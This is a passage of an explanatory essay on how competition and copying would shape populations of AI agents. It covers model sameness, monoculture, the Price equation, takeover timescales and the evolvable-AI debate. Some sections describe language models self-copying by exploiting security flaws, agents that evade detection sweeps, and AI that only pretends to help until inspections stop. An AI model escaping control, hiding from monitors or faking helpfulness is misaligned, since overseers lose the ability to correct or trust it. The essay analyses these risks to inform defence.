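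Fortier and colleagues also tried to replace Llama's most common metaphor for time, a river, with a sandwich. Adding one example of the sandwich metaphor to the instruction-tuning data had no visible effect. The model began to use it only when the data repeated the example five to seven times. But a single example of an answer the model already tended to give made that answer more common.

Hossain and colleagues studied preference tuning by training three open-weight models with a reinforcement-learning method and comparing them with the original versions. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so this training did not reproduce the high correlation among the strongest models. The companies' own training is far more extensive and may have other effects.

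These experiments make preference tuning less likely as the main cause, but they don't separate the effect of shared human text from that of text written by other models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that recent base models such as Llama may have learned from other models' output. A base model's preference for rivers may therefore come from human writers, an earlier chatbot or both. Researchers could test this by training one group of models only on text from before chatbots became common, and another on the same amount of text with chatbot output mixed in.

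None of these studies isolates the effect of shared benchmarks or shared customers. Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy may reflect developers copying whatever raises scores, or there may be only a few good ways to answer the questions, which developers would find even without contact. Similarities among anoles could also come from common ancestry or common problems, but these explanations are easier to tell apart because the anoles live on separate islands.

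### When many decision-makers rely on similar models

In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many decision-makers use the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that this can make decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each method it replaces.

Suppose ten firms have ten jobs each, and 100 good applicants and many weaker ones apply to every firm. Each firm's recruiter overlooks a random 20 of the good applicants. The chance that all ten recruiters overlook a given good applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so the firms can fill practically every job with a good applicant. The firms then all adopt the same program, which overlooks only ten good applicants. Every firm now makes half as many mistakes, but the same ten people are overlooked by every firm and get no job, and ten jobs go to weaker applicants.

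Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model rated highest. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have got no interviews. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference is not necessarily all unfair.

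The harm also depends on who is counted. In another simulation, each firm could hire one person. Among the settings that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same one. They did best with the latest models from five companies, whose greater accuracy outweighed their correlated errors. Applicants who found jobs did best when all firms used one model, because favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses a different model of hiring, proves a limit on how much total welfare can be lost, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in such markets.

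Similarity among buyers could also reduce the variety of sellers. If the buyers in an economy of AI agents were themselves agents built on similar models, they might all misjudge a useful new type of seller. Such a seller could survive if buyers made different mistakes, because a few might still buy from it.

### Where variety remains

Prompting can recover some variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models that they were poets known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a labelling model could classify. But many more responses became hard to classify, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which may have been chance. The wording clearly became more varied, but the evidence for new ideas is weaker.

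Open-weight models add variety too. Davey and colleagues found that the OLMo 2 and Mistral models gave more varied answers than most others, and the open-weight judges' errors were only weakly related to those of the strongest models. Some of this variety comes from poor performance. In some languages, the text from the smallest models in Davey and colleagues' study was varied because it was incoherent. If customers pay for accuracy, competition would tend to remove such models first.

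Models also differ in ways that matter for competition among agents. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, Claude agents became richer by cooperating, while GPT-4o agents under the same rules did not. Models that give similar answers when asked for a metaphor may still behave differently when money is at stake.

Competition can reward difference as well as accuracy. Kim and colleagues cite a model by Manish Raghavan in which a competitor may do better with a less accurate language model if its rivals do not use it. Suppose ten agents each offer customers one slogan. Nine offer the same slogan, which customers choose 60% of the time, and the tenth offers a different one, which they choose the other 40%. If the nine share their sales equally, each gets less than 7%, while the tenth gets 40%. The tenth agent has this advantage because its slogan is rare, and loses it if the other nine copy the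 slogan.

New models also replace old ones quickly. Chen describes the pool of available models as fast-churning, and a model that customers soon abandon for a newer one has little time to displace its rivals. But even with rapid turnover, a few companies could take turns leading the market, and each new leading model could be much like the last.

### People do the copying

Today's models resemble one another more than people do in several tests, but several separately trained lineages still exist. Their survival does not show that competition among self-copying agents would preserve them, because people now decide which models continue. Investors can fund an unprofitable developer for years, and a company can withdraw a model that still has paying customers. In an economy where agents paid for their own copies, a type that lost money would depend on somebody choosing to support it.

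The sameness of current models is also poor evidence about what selection among agents would produce. If Fortier and colleagues are right, much of this sameness appears while developers train a base model, before customers can compare the model with its rivals. Selection could later increase the differences between agents, as it did when Pilgrim and colleagues paid copies of one model for accuracy in one market and for brevity in another.

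Today's models do indicate how much variety such an economy might start with. If its first agents ran on models from five companies, they would have five lineages but might share many of the same blind spots. A new kind of fraud that deceived agents from one lineage could then deceive agents from the other four, and the survivors might be the few agents that ran on a weaker, less popular model.

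## How exact copying and deliberate design change selection

RNA molecules and bacteria make copying errors, and those errors supplied most of the new types in the experiments that started from a single ancestor. A computer can copy an agent's file without errors, and a developer can change the file on purpose.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates two ways in which the average of a trait can change. Agents with more of the trait may leave more copies, and copies may differ from the agents they came from. In symbols,

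w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ).

Here zᵢ is how much of the trait agent i has, and wᵢ is how many copies it leaves in the next round, counting itself if it survives. Δzᵢ is the average difference in the trait between those copies and agent i. On the left, w̄ is the mean number of copies per agent, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average for the trait. The covariance is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. E is an average over all the agents in the first round.

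Exact copying makes every Δzᵢ zero, so the last term disappears, but the covariance remains and selection still works at full strength. In the earlier example, half the population are cheap agents, which leave two successors each, and half are careful agents, which leave one. If z is 1 for cheap agents and 0 for careful ones, z̄ is the share of cheap agents. The mean number of successors is 1.5 and the covariance is 0.25, so the share of cheap agents rises by 0.25/1.5, or 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3.

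With two types, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in their number of successors, where p is the share of one type. It falls to zero when p reaches 1, because all the agents are then identical. Under exact copying, selection can therefore spread the best type already present, but change then stops, even if a much better design is possible.

The last term can also oppose selection. If owners turn a quarter of the cheap agents' successors into careful agents by adding a checking step, the term is 0.5 × 2 × (−0.25) = −0.25. This cancels the covariance, so cheap agents remain half the population. The term can change a population even without selection, as prompt rewriting may have done in Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral runs.

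### How long a takeover takes

Suppose one agent in a million belongs to a type that grows 1% faster per generation than the rest, and every copy is exact. The ratio of this type to the others multiplies by 1.01 each generation, so it reaches half the population after

ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390 generations.

If a generation lasts a day, the type reaches half the population in less than four years. After 700 generations it still makes up only about 0.1%, so someone who checked halfway through might conclude nothing was happening. Going from half to 99.9% takes only about 700 more generations.

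| Advantage per generation | Generations from one in a million to half | One generation a day | One generation an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 38 years | 19 months |
| 1% | 1,390 | 3.8 years | 58 days |
| 10% | 145 | 5 months | 6 days |

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that selection among AI types may take many human generations if the best type starts rare or has only a small advantage. The time this takes depends on how many AI generations fit into a human one. If AIs are copied daily, about 9,000 generations fit into 25 years, so even a 0.1% advantage would matter within a lifetime.

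The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant, but if rare types did better, the advantage would shrink as a type spread. It also leaves out luck, which matters because one in a million is a single agent in a population of a million. In the standard model of random reproduction, a single newcomer with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of founding a lasting lineage. A company that launched 500 copies at once would almost eliminate the risk of the type dying out early, and would shorten the wait by about 620 generations.

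### What error correction can and cannot stop

DNA copying is very accurate. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, give an initial error rate of about one in 100,000 letters, which proofreading and repair reduce at least a hundredfold. Software can be copied much more accurately. If an operator checks each copy against a 256-bit checksum (a short number calculated from the whole file) before running it, a random error has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of going undetected.

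Bostrom thought advanced life forms could make mutation in this narrow sense negligible. Uploads could check a copy against the original several times before running it. Designers of tiny self-copying machines could encrypt the control system, so that any random change would almost certainly destroy the machine rather than produce a new kind.

Bostrom thought new types of upload could still arise. Uploads that share mental modules might combine them with unexpected effects. New abilities might interact unpredictably with old ones, and individuals might change as they grow, learn and meet new ideas. To prevent this, a society might have to ban experiments, enhancement and any reorganisation, and he considered such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself.

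Software agents could vary in similar ways. Two exact copies of an agent will differ after a month if each keeps notes about its own customers. If the operator then copies the one with the more profitable notes, the difference becomes heritable even though no file was miscopied. This is why Rana and Singh want risk assessors to examine the whole system around a model, not just the model, for signs that it can evolve.

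Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used Price's equation in a 2007 post, "No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices", to explain why some things that multiply hardly evolve. Complex adaptations require accurate inheritance because they take many rounds of selection, each building on the last. Companies don't pass on their traits accurately enough for this. If each spin-off kept half of its parent's advantage, only about 0.1% would remain after ten generations. Encrypted nanodevices have the opposite problem, because their copies are either perfect or broken, so there are no improvements for selection to accumulate.

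AI agents can be copied as accurately as the nanodevices, but their owners have a reason to keep changing them. Computer viruses are a partial precedent. Boudry and Friederich note that most of them multiply at different rates without mutation or recombination, which makes them only marginally Darwinian. Selection can change how common each of these viruses is, but people write most of the new ones.

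Exact copying can protect existing diversity, but it can also prevent new diversity. Two clades coexisted for a long time in one of Lenski's flasks before one died out, and both might have survived if there had been no mutations. The RNA in the Tokyo experiment, however, would have remained a single type without copying errors. A market of exactly copied agents could keep the niches it had already filled, but no new type would fill an empty niche unless somebody designed it.

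### What designers do with an empty niche

A designer who had read the recipe for the liquid in Lenski's flasks would have noticed the unused citrate immediately. Boudry and Friederich add that engineers can replace a whole design at once, whereas paradigmatic Darwinian evolution mostly proceeds in small steps. They expect AI systems that improve themselves to be able to do what engineers do.

Whether developers fill empty niches depends on what they can earn there. Suppose customers spend $100 million a year on coding agents and would spend $10 million on agents that decipher old manuscripts, and 20 equally good developers split the revenue equally in whichever market they enter. If all 20 build coding agents, each earns $5 million, and one that switched to manuscripts would earn $10 million. After one switches, a second would not follow, because it would earn $5 million from manuscripts,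 compared with about $5.3 million if it stayed in coding.

If a manuscript agent costs over $5 million more a year to design and run, no developer switches to it and the niche stays empty. Developers also stay put if demand for coding is so large that they do not crowd one another, for much the same reason that abundant rewards removed diversity in Avida. Design helps developers find both the leader's methods and the gaps the leader has left more quickly, but it does not change which of them is more profitable.

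Designers can also make the same choice at the same time. If all 20 developers asked similar models where to invest and every model recommended manuscripts, each developer would earn half a million dollars. They could correct this within months, but some might have gone bankrupt by then.

AI systems increasingly help to design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) divides this process into two parts. People set the fitness function by deciding which systems receive computing power, while each program determines which descendants it is likely to produce. In an economy without a central authority, earnings could instead determine which systems receive computing power.

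A lineage's skill at design would then matter more than its current efficiency. Suppose two lineages start equally common. The first grows 10% faster per generation, but the second gains one percentage point on it each generation through better design. The second lineage grows just as fast after ten generations and is just as common after about twenty. If better designers also produce better designers, its lead keeps widening, which favours a takeover by a single lineage. This would not happen if the easy improvements ran out or the other lineage could copy them.

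### Improvements that spread without replacing anyone

Horizontal transfer lets a trait spread without the lineage that invented it spreading too. Suppose 100 lineages are equally common and one discovers a skill that raises its growth by 5% per generation. If only its descendants can have the skill, the lineage grows from 1% to 99% of the population in about 190 generations. If every other lineage copies the skill within ten generations, the inventor's lineage reaches only about 1.6%. Nearly all the lineage diversity survives, but all 100 lineages now have the same skill. In Price's equation, the copied skill appears in the last term, because the recipients change without leaving more descendants.

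Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe several ways AI systems could acquire abilities from outside their own lineage, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Developers can merge models or exchange *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that give a model a new ability. A language model can also search public code for something useful, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from other lineages.

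Müller and his colleagues argue that sharing improvements between lineages could make AI evolution faster and more directed than evolution in nature. On the other side of the debate about evolving AI, Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when lineages share improvements so freely that their lines of descent become tangled. Both claims can be true, because sharing helps the whole population adapt faster but gives any single lineage less chance to outcompete the others by adapting first.

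How much lineage diversity this protects depends on what agents can copy. An adapter normally works only on the base model it was made for, so it helps closely related agents more than unrelated ones. A written procedure or a software tool can pass between unrelated models. If a company keeps its weights secret, competitors can still copy its best prompts, but not the abilities that come from expensive training, and its lead might depend on those abilities.

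Copying can replace the recipient if it goes far enough. A struggling agent that takes one tool from the leader continues its own lineage, but that lineage ends if the agent takes the leader's weights, prompts and tools and keeps only its own name and bank account.

### Clans of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagined an economy run by *ems*, his word for uploaded human minds. An employer today has to share the best workers with other employers, but one who could copy workers would have little reason to hire the second best. Hanson therefore expected most ems to descend from perhaps a few hundred people, those whose copies were the most productive workers. He called all the copies of one person a *clan*.

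If 500 clans of equal size made up a population of billions, the effective number of types by ancestry would be 500, far fewer than among billions of unrelated people but far more than three or four. Functional diversity need not fall as much, because a clan could train some of its copies as lawyers and others as engineers. Hanson assumes that differences in productivity between people persist after training, and that no one original is best at everything. If one original were best at everything, his argument would lead to a single clan.

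In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition might favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. An emulation that fears deletion may hide its mistakes or demand pay for its own survival. A group whose members accept deletion can test one emulation thoroughly, make thousands of copies for a task, and erase them afterwards.

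Regular erasure would also limit the variation that Bostrom thought error correction could not prevent. If a group replaced its members every evening with fresh copies of the tested original, each copy would have only a day to learn, mature or change its mind. Bostrom feared that this much control would require a static society. But a superorganism could impose it on its own members while still competing with others, and its managers could still release an improved original. Variation within each group would then almost disappear, and selection would act mainly between groups.

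### The dispute over evolvable AI

The current dispute is about who does the selecting. In a 2026 PNAS paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned of AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution, as The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* describes it. They thought catastrophe was less likely if people chose which systems leave descendants, as in breeder settings, than in open ecosystems, but that current methods were moving towards open ecosystems.

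In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the long version of his PNAS commentary, Boudry disagrees about one of their main examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine. This system repeatedly rewrites coding agents, tests the new versions and keeps an archive of them. Boudry points out that success on coding tests chosen by people largely determines which agents have offspring. He regards this as domestication, however inventive the rewriting may be.

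Müller and colleagues also argued that freely available models already have so many selectors, from hobbyists to rival companies, that the process resembles ecology more than farming. Boudry answers that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs for different purposes without central control, and they produced many kinds of dog. In his view, having many selectors with different preferences makes AI less likely to converge on one type.

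Boudry's argument seems right as long as breeders want different things. A shepherd and a hunter want different dogs, and they can keep their breeds apart by controlling which animals mate. But a thousand companies that all buy whichever agent scores highest on the same test are in effect one breeder. AI developers can also borrow from one another's lines much more easily than dog breeders can, so even developers with different aims might end up with agents that share many traits.

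The two sides also disagree about whether breeding keeps people in control. Müller and colleagues argue that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk yield, which do not help the animals escape, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weaker for agents that can run code and spend money, because a chess program can only choose moves.

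In their reply, Müller and colleagues add that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders also selected for outward traits for thousands of years without knowing genetics. Exact copying makes the problem more serious for AI, because every copy of an agent has the faults its developer missed, whereas a breeder's dogs are not identical. If an agent fails disastrously on one task in a million, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If a million copies then do one task each per day, the failure happens about once a day.

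Müller and colleagues discuss how soon open evolution might begin, citing an experiment in which language models exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation. They argue that regulators should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that such precaution tends to ignore what people lose by giving up a technology. He still supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents, and thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape human control, by accident or because someone releases them.

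Both sides agree that, if that happens, attempts to remove the agents will select among them. Suppose a million agents are at large and 100 of them have a feature that hides them from the program used to find them. Each sweep deletes 99% of the others. The hidden type makes up 0.01% of the agents before the first sweep, 1% after it, 50% after the second and 99% after the third, even with no copying errors or new designs. Boudry expects defenders to adapt as well, as they have in their long contest with computer viruses, and doubts that either side would win permanently. Defenders who used several unrelated detection methods would make it harder for one type to survive every sweep.

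## Whether agents can compete alike and still value different things

Selection acts on what agents do, so an agent's ultimate goals affect its share of the population only if they change its behaviour. Suppose one agent wants the universe to contain as many gardens as possible and another wants as many libraries as possible. Both need money and computing power. If each concludes that it can best achieve its goal by first multiplying as fast as possible, the two will compete in the same way, and selection will favour neither. The population could then have value diversity without functional diversity.

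The agents that lose in Bostrom's scenarios spend resources on what they value while they are still competing. A patient agent would wait.

### Competing now and spending later

Money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so the strategy that gathers them fastest is a good one for almost any agent, including one with unusual values. That agent can work out the strategy itself or copy a successful rival, then spend what it has gathered on what it values once competition ends.

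*The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019, AI Alignment Forum) applies an argument about games to AI. The assumption is roughly that people with AI systems that share their values can gain as much lasting influence as an equally well-resourced AI with other values, by doing what that AI would do. The name comes from a proof that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses has no strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy as if playing second, because an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

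Waiting makes sense only if competition ends, as a race to settle space might. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies more than a few billion light years away are receding too fast for anyone ever to reach them. Agents that care about happiness could spread almost as fast as agents that care only about spreading, then turn to happiness when they arrive at the last reachable galaxies. If the two kinds started out equal, each might end up with about half the galaxies.

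### What it costs to spend early

Suppose two agents start with equal wealth. One grows by 10% a period, and the other grows by 9% because it spends a little on what it values. After 500 periods, the ratio of the second agent's wealth to the first's is

(1.09/1.10)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0104,

so the second agent holds about 1% of the total. The result depends heavily on when and how often it spends:

| What the second agent does | Its share after 500 periods |
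|---|---|
| Spends nothing | 50% |
| Gives up one point of growth in each of the last 50 periods | 39% |
| Spends half its wealth at the start and nothing afterwards | 33% |
| Gives up one point of growth in every period | 1% |

Spending a large amount once does much less damage than spending a little every period. The steady spender also gets less of what it wants, because a patient agent could spend about 870 times as much in period 500 as the steady spender has spent in total by then.

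The steady spender is still about 5 × 10¹⁸ times richer than when it started, so it has been outcompeted only in its share of the total. It can grow richer while losing share only if the total is free to grow. In a market with a fixed number of places, an agent type with 1% of the total would have about 2% of the places it began with. After another 500 periods at the same rates, its share would be about one in 10,000. If the market had room for 10,000 agents, only one would be of this type, and a single bankruptcy could eliminate the type.

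Fixed or slowly growing resources are the more realistic assumption in the long run. Bostrom points out that even if a civilisation expanded in every direction at the speed of light, its resources would grow only polynomially, too slowly to keep up with unlimited copying. He also notes that property rights would protect only what agents already own. Nobody owns the rest of the universe, so the fastest growers could claim most of it.

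Not every agent would want to wait. If wealth grows by 10% a period, an agent gains by waiting one more period only if it values a garden next period more than about 91% as much as a garden today. Less patient agents will spend now and lose share. Competition can therefore select for patience even if it does not distinguish between gardens and libraries.

An agent can also be too patient. If competition never ends, an agent always has a reason to wait one more period before pursuing its goals, and one that always waits will never pursue them. The population might contain many different goals, none of which ever affects the world. Even this hidden variety might not last, because chance gradually eliminates some types even when all are equally fit.

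### Goals that are harder to pursue

Some goals rule out the most competitive strategy. An agent that wants ancient forests to remain standing cannot burn them for fuel now and restore them later. An agent that objects to the act of lying, and not just to a world full of lies, cannot copy a rival that succeeds by fraud.

Some goals make it harder to find reliable help. An agent that wants money can check its bank balance to see whether an assistant, a company or a successor is doing what it wants. An agent that wants people to lead good lives has no such simple check, and its assistants might learn to make lives merely look good. Agents with simple goals may also find it easier to form alliances, because they have less to negotiate.

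People are also at a disadvantage because many of us do not yet know what we would want to do with vast resources. Somebody has to survive to decide, and keeping people alive and safe costs money. Rivals might also talk us out of our values. An AI that faithfully followed its owner's instructions would repeat the owner's mistakes, which a rival AI acting for itself would avoid.

The proof about noughts and crosses also relies on one player's gain being the other's loss. Two competing agents can both lose, which gives an advantage to those that care less about the damage. Suppose two equally strong agents claim the same data centres. If neither gives way, they fight. Each has a 30% chance of winning, and there is a 40% chance that the fight destroys everything.

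Suppose winning is worth 10 to each agent and destruction is worth 0. If they fight, each has a 0.3 chance of winning, and there is a 0.4 chance of destruction. The ruthless agent gets nothing of value if its rival wins, so fighting is worth 3 to it and giving way is worth 0. The other agent also cares about the people whom the data centres serve, and values its rival's victory at 7. Fighting is therefore worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.1 to it, and giving way is worth 7. If it expects the ruthless agent to fight, it gives way and the ruthless agent takes everything. The two agents have the same strength and the same options, but they act differently because their values differ. Binding agreements could prevent this outcome if both agents could make them.

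### Goals that change along the way

A patient agent also has to make sure that whoever eventually spends its wealth still shares its goal. If agents can do this with few resources, the distant future might reflect whatever the first agents happened to want. Otherwise, competition may keep shaping values for as long as it lasts.

Suppose agents redesign themselves every period and sometimes end up with different goals. An agent that never checks its new design grows by 10%, but 1% of its resources pass to successors with other goals, so the resources still devoted to its original goal grow by 8.9% (1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089). Moderate checks that reduce growth by 0.2 percentage points and cut the loss to 0.1% raise this figure to about 9.7%. Exhaustive checks that reduce growth by two points and prevent every loss lower it to 8%. An agent with a definite goal therefore does best with checks that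 prevent most of these losses but not all.

However, an agent that is content with whatever its successors want needs no checks and loses nothing when their goals change. Its lineage grows by the full 10%. If it starts with the same resources as the agent that makes moderate checks, only about 20% of the resources will serve the moderate checker's original goal after 500 periods. Competition could then favour agents that care about having powerful successors of any kind.

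The main objection is that advanced agents might need very little effort to check that their goals are preserved. An agent could keep its goal in a separate component and improve only its knowledge and planning. But current AI systems are not cleanly divided this way, and freezing a component labelled "goal" would not necessarily preserve what the agent wants. The agent's understanding of the world may change so much that the old goal no longer has a clear meaning.

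Bostrom suggests a safety pact, in which an agent lets a trusted party reverse any change that the agent would have rejected beforehand. For an upload, the trusted party could be a copy made before the change. Such a pact might prevent sudden changes, but the copy would have to judge a mind that may be much more capable than its own. Small losses also add up. If 0.1% of the agents that share a goal abandon it each generation and no others adopt it, about 61% still have it after 500 generations.

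Even permanent competition need not lead every agent to the same values, because most of an agent's environment consists of other agents, and many different arrangements among them could be stable. Animals still carry genes and habits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since.

### When helping others is the competitive strategy

So far, using resources for anything but growth has been only a disadvantage. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* describes a model in which it can benefit an agent, because others help in return. Each AI instance either provides a service to people, using a fraction c of its resources, or uses everything to copy itself. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, hits every instance at once, and people restore some of them. A type is defined by how often its instances help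 people.

In the simplest case, people restore only the instances that helped, and AI cannot restore itself. If a shock occurs in each generation with probability p, the type that grows fastest in the long run helps a fraction p/c of the time, or always if p is larger than c.

One of the paper's simulations sets p at 5% and c at 10%. In a normal generation, an instance leaves two copies if it does not help and 1.8 if it does. In a shock, it leaves one copy if it helped and none otherwise. The growth rates of the six types in the simulation follow from these numbers:

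| How often the type helps | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a shock | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | × 2.00 | × 0 | Dies out |
| 10% | × 1.98 | × 0.10 | × 1.71 |
| 25% | × 1.95 | × 0.25 | × 1.76 |
| 50% | × 1.90 | × 0.50 | × 1.78 |
| 75% | × 1.85 | × 0.75 | × 1.77 |
| Always | × 1.80 | × 1.00 | × 1.75 |

The less helpful types increase their share in calm periods, and the more helpful ones do so when shocks come close together. These reversals only delay exclusion, because the type that helps half the time eventually outgrows the rest. Starting from equal numbers, it would take about 910 generations on average to outnumber the type that helps 75% of the time by a hundred to one. In the model, a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year, so this would take at least two centuries.

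The advantage of helping is also easily lost. With these values of p and c, selection favours no help at all if people choose correctly whom to restore in fewer than about 74% of cases. Even if they always choose correctly, selection favours no help once AI can restore itself about 53% as well as people can. Choosing correctly takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, selection among people favours those who leave the work to others.

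People could instead punish AI that does not help, but harsh punishment can favour AI that only pretends to. In the paper's example, helping reduces the number of copies an instance makes by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and inspectors misjudge 10% of the instances that don't pretend. Genuine helpers do best only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's copies. Above that range, pretenders do better because they are never punished, while genuine helpers sometimes are by mistake. The population might then appear to share human values until inspections stopped.

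Real helpfulness can also be a poor guide to how AI will behave later. In simulations that began after a period of human control, AI still helped at least 87% of the time on average during the next human generation, which spanned 50 AI generations. In the long run, selection favoured helping only 20–48% of the time.

AI may continue to help people, but not enough for them to survive. The outcome can depend on luck. In 52% of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of shocks, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to allow lasting human growth. The paper presents its thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because quantities such as the frequency of shocks are hard to estimate.

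The model defines alignment by behaviour, not by goals. An agent that cares about people and one that only wants to be rescued belong to the same type if they help equally often. Selection for helpfulness could therefore preserve a mixture of values, but it does not favour agents that would keep helping when doing so no longer benefited them.

### Play and art as costly display

Agents might also keep devoting resources to play or art because it advertises their abilities. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of a large tail, so weaker birds cannot easily fake the signal. Similarly, an agent that composed elaborate music might prove to possible partners that it had skill and computing time to spare, which would help it compete.

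Bostrom considers this possible but gives several reasons to doubt it. Many extravagant displays in nature serve to attract mates, which agents that copy themselves don't need. Agents may also have ways to prove what they can do that use fewer resources. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and an auditor might inspect an agent's code or accounts directly. An agent might want to prove, for example, that it controls 1,000 spare computers. If an audit uses one computer for a day and a convincing symphony uses 100, agents that choose the audit will have more left for growth. Display would be more likely to persist where inspection fails, perhaps for originality, which an auditor may not be able to measure.

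Even if costly display survived, it might not be worth preserving. Bostrom's examples include the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, where rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth. Agents could prove their wealth just as well by running meaningless calculations as by writing music.
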